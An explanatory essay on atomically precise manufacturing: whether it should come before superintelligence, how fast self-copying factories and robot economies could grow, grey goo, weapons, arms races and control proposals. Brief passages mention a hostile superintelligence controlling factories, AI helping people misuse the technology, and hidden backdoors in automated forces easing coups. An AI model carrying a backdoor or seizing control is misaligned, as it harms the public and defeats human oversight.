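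Suppose that undefended nanotechnology carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and the arrival of superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk. If nanotechnology comes 30 years before superintelligence, the chance of surviving both is 0.995<sup>30</sup> × 0.8, or about 69 percent. If superintelligence comes first and provides defences within three years of nanotechnology's arrival, the chance is about 79 percent. With these invented numbers, developing nanotechnology first would be safer only if people used the 30 years to cut the risk from superintelligence from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

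The extra computing power makes that less likely. A summary of the book, *Superintelligence 27*, sets out why Bostrom thought faster hardware progress was probably bad on balance:

- AI would arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.
- Developers could succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built.
- Once someone had a powerful AI program, plenty of hardware would be ready to run it, so its abilities could grow very quickly.
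- Small projects, which may take less care, would have a better chance of getting there first.

A sudden 5,000-fold gain in efficiency would be an extreme case. It equals about 12 doublings, or some 25 years of progress if efficiency doubled every two years.

Bostrom seems to have become more cautious about timing. In 2003 he concluded that the overall risk was lowest if people developed superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". By 2014 he was treating the earlier arrival of superintelligence as a drawback, though he still preferred it to come before nanotechnology.

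### Objections to the argument

Bostrom's preferred order, superintelligence before nanotechnology, only helps if the superintelligence is safe. He expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly, along with nearly every other technology people can foresee. If it were hostile, people would face both dangers at once, with the AI in control of the factories. His argument is therefore a reason to make AI safe before developing nanotechnology, but a much weaker reason to hurry AI.

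Even a safe superintelligence might have to protect people in ways they would dislike. A commenter in *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, an online discussion of the book, points out that stopping every misuse of dangerous technologies could require total surveillance. The need for such surveillance would depend on how easily molecular factories could spread and whether their makers could limit what the factories produce.

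Others doubt that anyone can change the order. *Differential technological development*, which collects Bostrom's writings on the subject, quotes his conjecture that people will eventually develop every important capability unless research effectively stops. He argues that funding can still change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that these things matter. This seems right for molecular manufacturing, where even a modest budget could make a difference because few groups work on it.

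Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, thinks Bostrom may have underestimated the risk of waiting for AI. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, so something may destroy most civilisations before they spread through space. Runaway AI is an unlikely cause because it would probably spread visibly itself. If we have yet to face this danger, it is more likely to be something else, and a long wait for AI would be riskier than it looks. A commenter there replies that an AI could wipe out its makers without colonising the galaxy. The argument is too uncertain to settle which technology should come first, because the main obstacle to spreading through space may just as well be one we have already passed, such as the origin of life.

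### Copying brains

Nanotechnology could also lead to AI through whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its processes on a computer. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists uploading among the likely uses of molecular manufacturing, which could supply both the scanners and the computers.

It is unclear how much computing an emulation would need. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second to model neurons as they fire, and 10<sup>22</sup> to include their electrical behaviour in more detail. Drexler's cubic-centimetre computer could emulate about 1,000 brains at the lower figure but only a tenth of one at the higher.

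Scanning is probably harder. The benchmark processor is about as small as a synapse, the junction between two neurons, so in principle scanning devices could sit among the cells of a living brain. But one benchmark processor for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would give off about 5,000 watts of heat at full speed, while a brain uses about 20 watts, so the devices would have to be much simpler and slower. *Nanomedicine* outlines one with 2,000 gates, a clock rate of 1,000 cycles a second and a width of 33 nanometres. A scanner would also need sensors and a way to send its data out.

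According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom doubted both reasons some people had for hoping that emulations would be safer than other AI: that they would have human values, and that people would understand how they behave. An emulation good enough to do useful work might leave out parts of a person that matter morally, and it would be harder to understand once modified. Brain research might also give developers just enough insight to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying a particular person. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI would probably be worse than either emulation or carefully designed AI.

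Emulation would also leave a second transition, to superintelligent AI, still to come. Emulated people might manage that transition better than biological people, because they could think faster and work in larger numbers. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear.

### How the order looks in 2026

AI has advanced without molecular manufacturing. It runs on chips made by lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The best mechanosynthesis experiments place only a few carbon atoms at a time. Molecular manufacturing is therefore very unlikely to arrive before powerful AI, though superintelligence has not arrived yet either.

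This is close to the order Bostrom preferred, but no one chose it for his reasons, and it does not guarantee the great care he asked for. The two orders he considered also leave out a middle case, in which AI that falls short of superintelligence could help people develop molecular manufacturing without being able to protect them from it.

Snodin's point about computing also changes. Cheaper computers can't bring forward a kind of AI that already exists, but they could let people run much more of it. If computers were 5,000 times as efficient, the same power supply could run thousands of times as many copies of a model, or train much larger ones. The effect would depend on what else was scarce. If a shortage of computing were holding back AI research, that research could speed up a great deal, but chemistry would still have to wait for experiments.

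Even in simulation, the gain would be smaller than the increase in computing power. With 5,000 times as much computing power, density functional theory could handle a system about 17 times as large in the same time, while coupled cluster, which is more accurate, could handle one only 3.4 times as large.

The larger change might be in who can obtain computing power. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments can track and restrict them. If a small molecular factory could make better processors from common chemicals, chip controls would become much less effective, and governments would have to monitor the molecular factories, their feedstock or their electricity supply instead.

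## How fast molecular manufacturing could expand production

A molecular factory that could make processors might also be able to make another factory. Machinery that only just qualified as consequential APM would make its own mass in products every three days. If the product is a complete copy of the machinery, one kilogram becomes two after three days and four after six. Starting from a mass M<sub>0</sub>, the mass after t days is

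M = M<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/T</sup>

where T is the doubling time. Thirty doublings multiply the mass by about 1.07 billion, so one kilogram would become roughly a million tonnes in 90 days. The example factory in *Nanosystems*, which makes its own mass in about an hour, could in theory get there in 30 hours.

A million tonnes is modest by industrial standards, since the world's steelworks produce that much about every five hours. But ten more doublings, or another 30 days, would bring the total to about half the world's yearly steel output. Making goods for people would slow this growth, because machinery can't copy itself while it is making something else. If half the output went into copies, the mass would double every 5.1 days.

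### What stops the doubling

At the pessimistic figure of 56 million joules per kilogram of diamond, a factory that makes its own mass in three days uses about 216 watts per kilogram. The table shows when one kilogram of such machinery, doubling every three days, would reach various limits.

| Limit | Mass of machinery | Doublings | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses as much power as the whole world does now (18 trillion watts) | 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> kg | 36 | 109 |
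| Heat from nuclear or fusion power warms the Earth by about 0.6 °C | 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> kg | 42 | 127 |
| Solar panels to run it cover all land | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> kg | 45 | 134 |
| Contains as much carbon as all fossil fuel reserves | 10<sup>15</sup> kg | 50 | 150 |

Better engineering would delay these limits only briefly. A factory that used a tenth of the energy would reach each of the first three limits only ten days later. The heat limit applies mainly to power that doesn't come from sunlight, because sunlight warms the Earth whether or not a solar panel absorbs it. Three doublings after the 0.6 °C mark, the warming would be around 5 °C, even without counting feedbacks such as melting ice.

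The factory would also have to make its own power supply, which could slow its growth from the start, depending on how much the equipment weighs. Averaged over day and night, a good solar panel delivers about 40 watts per square metre, so each kilogram of machinery would need 5.4 square metres of panel. Ordinary glass panels weigh around 10 kilograms per square metre. If the factory made panels at the same rate as its other parts, it would have to produce 55 kilograms in total for each kilogram of new machinery, and the doubling time would rise from three days to 165. With plastic-film panels weighing 100 grams per square metre, the doubling time would be about 4.6 days.

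A single part that the factory can't make could matter even more. Suppose the factory can make everything except a component that accounts for 1 percent of its mass, and an outside supplier delivers a kilogram of that component per day. Growth is exponential for about the first 25 days, until the machinery weighs about 300 kilograms. After that, the factory can add only 100 kilograms a day, so reaching a million tonnes would take about 27,000 years. A limited supply of purified feedstock could constrain growth in the same way.

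Shortages of scarce elements would affect the power supply before they affected a factory made mostly of carbon. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a lightweight solar grid supplying 100 trillion watts, about 5.5 times the world's present energy use, would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply the iodine, and panels might do without caesium. Binder's figures imply that, unless designers found a substitute, known copper resources would run out when panels covered little more than a quarter of the land, although he expects copper to become a problem only once they cover most of it.

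### Workers directed by AI

Robot factories may multiply in this way before molecular factories do. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how physical production could accelerate once AI can do human work. They expect this to happen in three stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

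In the first stage, manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them as they worked. AI would also plan whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
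| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People move out of office jobs that AI has taken over |

The online summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen "within a few years". A calculation supports the tenfold figure but not the timing. Tenfold is probably near the top of the plausible range. Productive firms may owe part of their lead to better workers, in which case the calculation counts some of the same advantage twice. Commenters also pointed out that most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, so doubling the number of manual workers would be difficult. Ten times the output would also need far more machines and materials, however well people work.

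### Factories that build factories

Human labour stops limiting production once robots can do every job, including making robots. The whole network of mines, power plants and factories must be able to make everything in it, but no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that this network could double in about a year with today's physical technology.

One estimate compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories devoted entirely to making more factories would take about two years to double. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that superhuman management would make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

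Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of its factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would be needed just as often, and each robot would have to cover about ten times as much of the factory cost. Allowing for this and for the difficulty of building factories quickly, they estimate one to two years, which cheap AI labour might cut to about one.

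They put less weight on the robot calculation, and at the end of their appendix they suggest "a few years" for the first doublings, which is slower than the headline figure. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Binder has since made a more careful estimate. Forethought interviewed him about it for its podcast in July 2026, but the research is his own. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He then applies a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that could grow fastest if all their output went into expansion. For a single industry that made everything it needed, the growth rate would be

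g = (yearly output − materials used − equipment worn out) / value of equipment

and the doubling time would be ln 2 / g. With hundreds of industries, the calculation finds the highest rate at which all of them can grow together. In Binder's central case g is 0.788 per year, which means doubling in a little under 11 months. Robots and computers replace all workers in this economy, but there is no other new technology.

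The central case leaves out several things that would change the speed. Binder adjusts for them in Part 1, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, and in a magazine article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026):

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Central case | about 11 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery included | well under two years |
| Half of output goes to consumption | 20 months |
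| Solar, batteries and nuclear replace fossil fuels, at today's costs | closer to two years |
| Cheaper, short-lived equipment and the best production methods since 1947 | four to eight months |

If copper, nickel, lead and zinc took two to three times as much equipment to mine, the growth rate would fall by only about 0.02 per year, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil would limit growth more. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, so growth would soon depend on electricity.

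These speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too few machine-tool plants and too many services, and Binder expects its output to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

Commenters on Part 1 suggested that advanced chips might slow the whole expansion, since chip plants are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment, so an economy could make up for the delay by investing more in chip plants. One commenter doubted that more money could speed up the plants enough, and Binder agreed that his tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

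The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the podcast episode with Binder, to a discussion forum raised a different caution. They thought Binder showed that an industrial explosion is possible but said very little about how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because the calculation assumes full automation from the start. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are far from being able to run a steelworks.

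### Why smaller machines might double faster

Davidson and Hadshar expect large robots to reach a limit on how fast they can build things, and developers to respond by making machines smaller. Shrinking machines raises their output per kilogram, which is the scaling rule behind *Nanosystems*. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 podcast page, calls the last stage of this shrinking atomically precise manufacturing.

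Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast such machines could multiply. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains, muscles and senses, and their numbers can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats take about six weeks. They conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

Flies prove that complex, self-copying machinery can double in days. But a fly's machinery is soft and works in water, so this doesn't show that stiff molecular factories could double as fast. Flies also get their sugars, fats and amino acids ready-made from other organisms, while an industrial system has to start with rock, air and sunlight. However, evolution wasn't selecting for the fastest possible design, so even faster doubling may be possible.

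Davidson and Hadshar's other argument is based on learning curves, the tendency of products to get cheaper as industry makes more of them. Using estimates from other industries, they judged that the cost of making a robot would halve after the number of robots had doubled one to five times. They assume that halving the cost also halves the doubling time. Solar panels fit this range, because their price has fallen about 20 percent with each doubling of installed capacity, or by half every 3.1 doublings.

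If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every k doublings, the doublings get shorter and shorter, and the total time stays small:

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time (k) | Growth in robots before they double weekly | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52-fold | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 140,000-fold | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 380-million-fold | 7.6 years |

Davidson and Hadshar check whether the Earth could support this. Five percent of the sunlight reaching it could power 10<sup>14</sup> robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far, so even the slowest case in the table fits within this limit. However, at 40 watts per square metre, the panels would cover about half the planet, oceans included.

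The learning curves make it plausible that doubling times would fall well below a year, but they are poor evidence for a particular final speed because they have to be extrapolated so far. If the fastest version is extended to a billion-fold increase, it implies robots that double in less than a second, which is absurd. Lower costs also don't guarantee faster growth, since a factory can get cheaper without getting quicker to build. Davidson and Hadshar point out that any one type of equipment that improved more slowly could hold back the rest.

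### The energy needed to make a power supply

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's work objected that a solar-powered factory can't double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make more panels. This time, called the energy payback time, is about a year for today's panels. Another commenter replied that no law of physics sets it at a year, and gave the example of duckweed, a floating plant that runs on sunlight and can double in about two days.

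In Part 4, Binder examines how short the payback time could get. He leaves out atomically precise manufacturing and other speculative technologies but allows for decades of ordinary engineering. Today's panels are heavy mainly because they must survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubled every few months, a panel would need to last only about a year, so Binder designs one as a thin plastic film, with batteries and power lines to match. For a grid with storage that sends power 1,000 kilometres, the payback time falls to 10.4 days.

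A payback time P limits the growth rate to 1/P and the doubling time to P ln 2, or 7.2 days in this case. However, the smelters and factories that make the grid also took energy to build. The faster the economy grows, the younger they are on average, and the less output they have had to spread that energy over. Binder's full payback time, in days, is therefore

P = 10.4 + 154g

with g now measured per day. Setting g equal to 1/P gives 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in building the plants bring it to 16. Across four grid designs, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month, even if every link in the supply chain adds up to twelve days of transport and waiting.

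So the objection is right that energy payback limits how fast production can grow, but the one-year limit applies only to present equipment. If energy were the only constraint, production could double in weeks without any nanotechnology. It is less certain that the rest of the economy could keep up. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much, but robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and he has no comparable calculation for them.

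According to Binder, a molecular factory that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would also double in weeks, because its batteries and wires would be subject to the same physics. If it used sunlight where it fell and avoided long-distance transport, he can't rule out energy production that doubles in several days.

### Whether rapid change needs nanotechnology

If Binder is right, molecular manufacturing would expand the power supply only a few times faster than the best conventional design. It might help more with chips and robots, because one factory could make all their parts, replacing the long supply chains that worry him. It is therefore plausible that nanotechnology would determine the final speed of growth, but this depends more on complicated products like chips and robots than on energy.

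The final speed may also matter less than it seems, because the Earth has room for only a few more doublings. Covering all land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 trillion watts, some 330 times what the world uses now, or 8.4 doublings. An economy that doubled every year would reach this limit in 8.4 years, and one that doubled every week in about two months. If robots became fully autonomous ten years before molecular factories arrived, they could bring the economy close to the limit first. Growth could continue in space, but on Earth nanotechnology would then matter mainly for getting more out of each kilogram and watt, as with the far more efficient processors Drexler designed.

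Advanced nanotechnology could also come before humanoid robots. One commenter asked why a superintelligent AI would bother with clumsy humanoid robots if it could develop nanotechnology directly. Davidson and Hadshar allow that the first doublings could be faster if AI quickly developed advanced nanotechnology. A molecular factory would then be pivotal, since one that started at one kilogram and doubled every three days could be using as much energy as the whole world does now in under four months. But it would need energy, feedstock and land from an economy still growing at its ordinary pace.

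Scientific progress could speed up without either kind of factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They use a standard economic model in which technology, A, grows at a rate that depends on research effort, S:

growth rate of A = α × S<sup>0.75</sup> × A<sup>−2.4</sup>

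Here α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that each extra researcher adds less, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work, and the −2.4 means that discoveries get harder as technology advances. Making progress ten times as fast requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research effort. Sustaining that pace for a decade requires another 29-fold increase, for a total of about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI increases research effort ten-million-fold over the decade after it matches human researchers.

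That leaves a large margin for experiments, which MacAskill and Moorhouse account for by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold. The margin is less safe than it appears, because their model lets extra thinking make up for missing experiments without limit. They concede in a footnote that the case is no longer clear if progress eventually has to wait for experiments that must be done one after another, a problem that molecular manufacturing faces.

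MacAskill and Moorhouse say the century of progress is an average across fields, and could come mostly from areas such as mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine made no progress. Their argument therefore doesn't guarantee that nanotechnology would arrive in that decade, and it could be right even if nanotechnology didn't arrive. They expect an industrial explosion to follow, with output at first doubling every few years or even months, and perhaps every few days or weeks when growth is fastest.

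They also think the Earth could support 100 times today's energy use by capturing the sunlight on less than 2 percent of its oceans or deserts. This estimate leaves out most of the losses in turning sunlight into electricity. If panels produced 40 watts per square metre, they would have to cover about 12 percent of the oceans or 30 percent of the land. That is still physically possible, but it would make the planet very different.

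Transformative change thus does not require nanotechnology. Output that doubled every year would grow far faster than it did in the industrial revolution, and Binder estimates that robots using known production methods could reach that rate. This supports Drexler's view that AI matters more than any particular physical technology. But all the estimates depend on automating physical work, which could take much longer than automating research.

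Molecular manufacturing would still make a large difference to competition between countries. Binder observes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If production doubled every week, a two-week head start would give the same advantage.

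## Weapons, self-replicating machines and arms races

A country with that kind of head start could use it to make weapons as well as goods. People who worry about molecular manufacturing usually fear one of three things: an accident that leaves machines copying themselves out of control, weapons built deliberately, or rivalry between states whose arsenals could grow very quickly. The accident is the most famous danger, but most people who have studied the subject now think it is the least likely.

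### Grey goo

Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones. He also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to start this. The scenario became known as "grey goo", although the machines need not be grey or gooey.

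Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to calculate how fast self-replicating machines could consume all living things. He estimated that the simplest machine able to live off natural material would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, its descendants could use up the carbon in all living things in a little over two hours.

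Distance and scarce elements would slow the spread of self-replicating machines. Wind would take weeks to carry them around the world from a single place. Published designs for diamond-like machinery use so much sulphur that collecting it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Freitas found that heat sets a tighter limit. He assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules. Machines that warmed the Earth by only about 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish, and he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming at once. Faster machines would give off heat more quickly, so satellites could detect them sooner.

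The 20-month estimate is probably too long. Freitas calculates the heat as if the last doubling produced a mass of machines equal to the mass of all living matter. By his own figures, the available carbon would make less than a quarter of that mass, and half of the machines would already exist when the last doubling began. With those corrections, the last doubling would take a little over two months at the same temperature. People would still notice, but they would have much less time to respond.

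Heat might not always give enough warning. Freitas also considered solar-powered machines that float in the air. He calculated that they would block most sunlight only about three and a half hours after the first detectable dimming. Dust monitors might find them earlier, but a defence would have to be ready beforehand.

Bacteria are the best evidence that grey goo would be hard to make. The fastest can double in 10 to 20 minutes, yet they have not eaten everything on Earth. Each kind can digest only certain things, its food runs out, and other organisms eat it. An artificial replicator would also run out of food, and one that could eat everything would need more elaborate digestive machinery than any bacterium has.

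Diamond-like parts would be another handicap because they hold more chemical energy than the plants and animals that would supply their carbon. The machine would have to burn much of the material it collected to build with the rest. Freitas also doubts that early molecular machinery would use energy much more efficiently than natural enzymes, which evolution has been improving for billions of years.

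An artificial replicator would have the advantage that nothing has evolved to eat or infect it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Our immune systems would have little defence against them. Such a replicator could do terrible damage without consuming the whole biosphere, so the comparison with bacteria is a good argument against the two-hour scenario but a weaker one against slower harm.

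The case against an accident is stronger, because useful factories don't need machines that can survive in the wild. In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler describe factories whose machinery stays fixed in place and depends on prepared chemicals. Such a factory could make all the parts for another factory, but none of its machines could survive outdoors. To survive there, a machine would have to find and digest food, move about, and carry its own instructions, which would all make it a worse factory. Shvydun and colleagues also think the chance of accidentally designing a machine that could do this is extremely small.

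Drexler later wrote that a misreading of his book had made molecular manufacturing "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. His own remark about a laboratory accident probably encouraged that reading.

Someone could still make grey goo deliberately. Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that somebody would probably try eventually, though he and Drexler both expected other dangers from the technology to come first.

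### Deliberate weapons

Open Philanthropy gives three reasons why APM would make weapons easier to develop and produce. Factories could make everything modern industry makes, and more, from common materials. They could also make more factories. Designers could build and test each prototype on the spot, then quickly improve it. These are also the main reasons for wanting the technology, so it would be difficult to get the benefits without the danger.

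Snodin divides the danger into two categories, which he takes from Bostrom's work on technologies that could make civilisation vulnerable:

- **Destructive power in many hands.** Ordinary people might get access to factories that could make weapons as destructive as nuclear bombs. Snodin finds this plausible if governments fail to control the technology.
- **Worse state weapons.** Even if only governments had the factories, they might build weapons more likely to end civilisation than any they have now. Such weapons seem unattractive, but Snodin thinks some states might accept the risk in return for a large enough advantage. He puts deliberate grey goo in this category.

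Limiting the factories to a few governments would help with the first problem but not the second. The number of owners matters when any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing one. With ten independent owners, the yearly risk is about 1 percent, and with 1,000 it is about 63 percent. Even a very low rate of misuse might therefore be too high if the technology spread widely.

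Snodin also points out that nanotechnology could make war less dangerous if states replaced nuclear and biological weapons with others that were more useful and less likely to kill everyone. Umbrello and Baum (2018) develop this idea in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, observing that most states have been moving towards accurate weapons that do less collateral damage. If molecular manufacturing made those weapons cheap, the United States and Russia might feel able to give up nuclear weapons and still deter an attack.

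This could happen, but cost is only one reason states keep nuclear weapons. A government might also fear that an opponent's accurate new weapons could destroy its nuclear forces, and respond by building more nuclear weapons or preparing to launch them sooner. Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that states would be more likely to use accurate weapons than nuclear ones.

They are more worried about terrorists and rogue states, which could build powerful arsenals small enough to hide. But they argue that few such groups want to cause global destruction, and that molecular manufacturing could also provide better sensors for finding them.

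### The 2008 survey

At a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, participants gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report these median answers, among others:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
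| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The median participant thought nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as an accident to cause extinction, and as likely as superintelligent AI.

The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn against putting much trust in the figures. They don't state how many people answered. They left out blank answers, although some people may have left an answer blank to mean zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also probably more worried about them than most experts are.

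The 5 percent figure looks high when the risk is broken into steps. Nanotechnology weapons can cause extinction by 2100 only if people develop the technology by then, somebody uses it to make and launch weapons on a huge scale, and the weapons kill everyone. If the first two steps each had a 50 percent chance, the last would need a 20 percent chance to give 5 percent overall. The survey had no questions about these steps, so it is better evidence of what this group feared in 2008 than of the actual risk.

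### Rivalry between states

Molecular manufacturing could lead states into a war that none of them wanted. Phoenix suggested to Open Philanthropy that the technology might start an arms race, or that one nation might use force to stop another from getting an advanced version of it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways in which fast technological progress could lead to war. If a country expected its rival to develop a working missile defence, it might attack while its own missiles were still useful. A leading power might also start a war to avoid being overtaken. Rapid production would leave less time to find an alternative to war.

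Umbrello and Baum think people overstate this danger. They write that only ten of about 200 nations have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. Chemical and biological weapons did not lead to a comparable race, and countries constantly improve their militaries without going to war.

History shows that arms races can be avoided. But nuclear weapons require scarce material and large, expensive plants, which has kept the number of competitors small and made their work easier to detect. A small factory that ran on common chemicals would remove both advantages.

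Molecular manufacturing would also make arms-control agreements harder to verify. If inspectors counted a country's weapons every 30 days, production capacity that doubled once a year could grow by only about 6 percent between visits, but capacity that doubled every three days could grow about 1,000-fold. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the factories continuously, because a country with few weapons one month could have a huge arsenal the next.

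### How AI changes the risks

The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden advance, except perhaps one from a secret crash programme. Snodin also expected many years of visible work by companies and universities, but he named AI as one of the main things that could prove him wrong.

Governments might not keep up if AI sped up the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. The same applies to slower decisions. A treaty that took ten years to negotiate would be ready in time if molecular manufacturing took 30 years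 to develop, but seven years late if AI cut that to three.

AI could also give more people the skills to misuse the technology. Umbrello and Baum dismiss grey goo partly because the few people who want to destroy all life are unlikely to know how. A capable AI that helped them would remove that protection, so preventing misuse of the AI would be as important as controlling the factories.

On the other hand, AI could help people design defences, search satellite data for unusual heat and check designs that customers send to a factory. Freitas argues that defenders have several advantages while hostile machines are still multiplying. They can build their equipment in advance, they don't have to copy themselves or hide, and breaking a complicated machine is usually easier than building one. Once the hostile machines stop multiplying and attack, only advance preparation remains fully useful.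 AI would therefore help most if people used it to build defences in advance.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, objected in 2000 that a protective system of nanomachines spread through the environment might malfunction and attack the living things it was supposed to protect.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could also help enforce treaties. Two countries might build their automated forces to obey an agreement, or let a neutral AI system enforce it. An AI inspector might be able to watch a factory around the clock and report only violations, which could make inspection more acceptable to governments with secrets to protect. But each side would have to be sure nobody had tampered with the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that hidden backdoors in automated forces could make coups easier.

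### Proposals for control

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety questions were resolved.

Freitas and Merkle reply in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a ban would make the world more dangerous. They expect it to fail and to slow mainly the responsible groups that would have developed defences. This is a good argument against stopping all research, much of which has nothing to do with weapons, but a weaker one against a narrow ban.

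Freitas had himself proposed a narrow ban in 2000, an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. Researchers could still simulate them. He also recommended constant infrared monitoring from satellites and a long-term programme of research on defences. His book with Merkle covers the history of such safety proposals, including guidelines that the Foresight Institute drew up around the same time. These state that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Factories don't need that ability, so the rule would barely restrict manufacturing.

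Deliberately built weapons are harder to rule out. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that factories could be limited to a range of products that excludes weapons, and Shvydun and colleagues suggest checking each product before a factory makes it. Such limits could stop most private owners from misusing a factory, but they would not stop a state that built its own. A single unrestricted factory could also produce many more factories like it.

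Treaties would therefore have to cover states. Umbrello and Baum note that existing agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would already apply to some of the products, and they suggest the international talks on autonomous weapons as a model for new agreements. Those talks began in 2014 and have not yet produced a binding treaty.

### Whether to speed up the research

Umbrello and Baum's paper is the broadest attempt to work out whether molecular manufacturing would be good or bad overall. They treat its total value as a sum:

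V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

The terms stand for general wealth (G), the environment (ε), military affairs (M), other surveillance (Σ), AI (A), space travel (S) and anything else (X). They judge the terms without putting numbers on them:

| Area | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| General wealth | Modest benefit, because extra goods matter less to people who already have plenty |
| Environment | Very large benefit, mainly from cheap solar power and removing carbon dioxide from the air |
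| Military affairs | Unclear, but perhaps a benefit if nuclear disarmament outweighs the danger from rogue groups |
| Surveillance | Unclear, since it could catch terrorists or help dictators |
| AI | Harm, possibly large, because faster computers could leave less time to make AI safe |
| Space travel | Large benefit, but not urgent |

They tentatively conclude that the total is positive, mainly because of climate change, but say that the conclusion could easily be wrong.

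Two of these judgements are now out of date. Umbrello and Baum wrote in 2018 that solar power was still too expensive to compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. It has since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity, so molecular manufacturing would have less to contribute. AI has also become powerful without molecular manufacturing, so the effect on AI now depends on what much cheaper computing would add. Because the climate benefit now counts for less, the overall judgement depends more on the military effects, which Umbrello and Baum found especially hard to judge.

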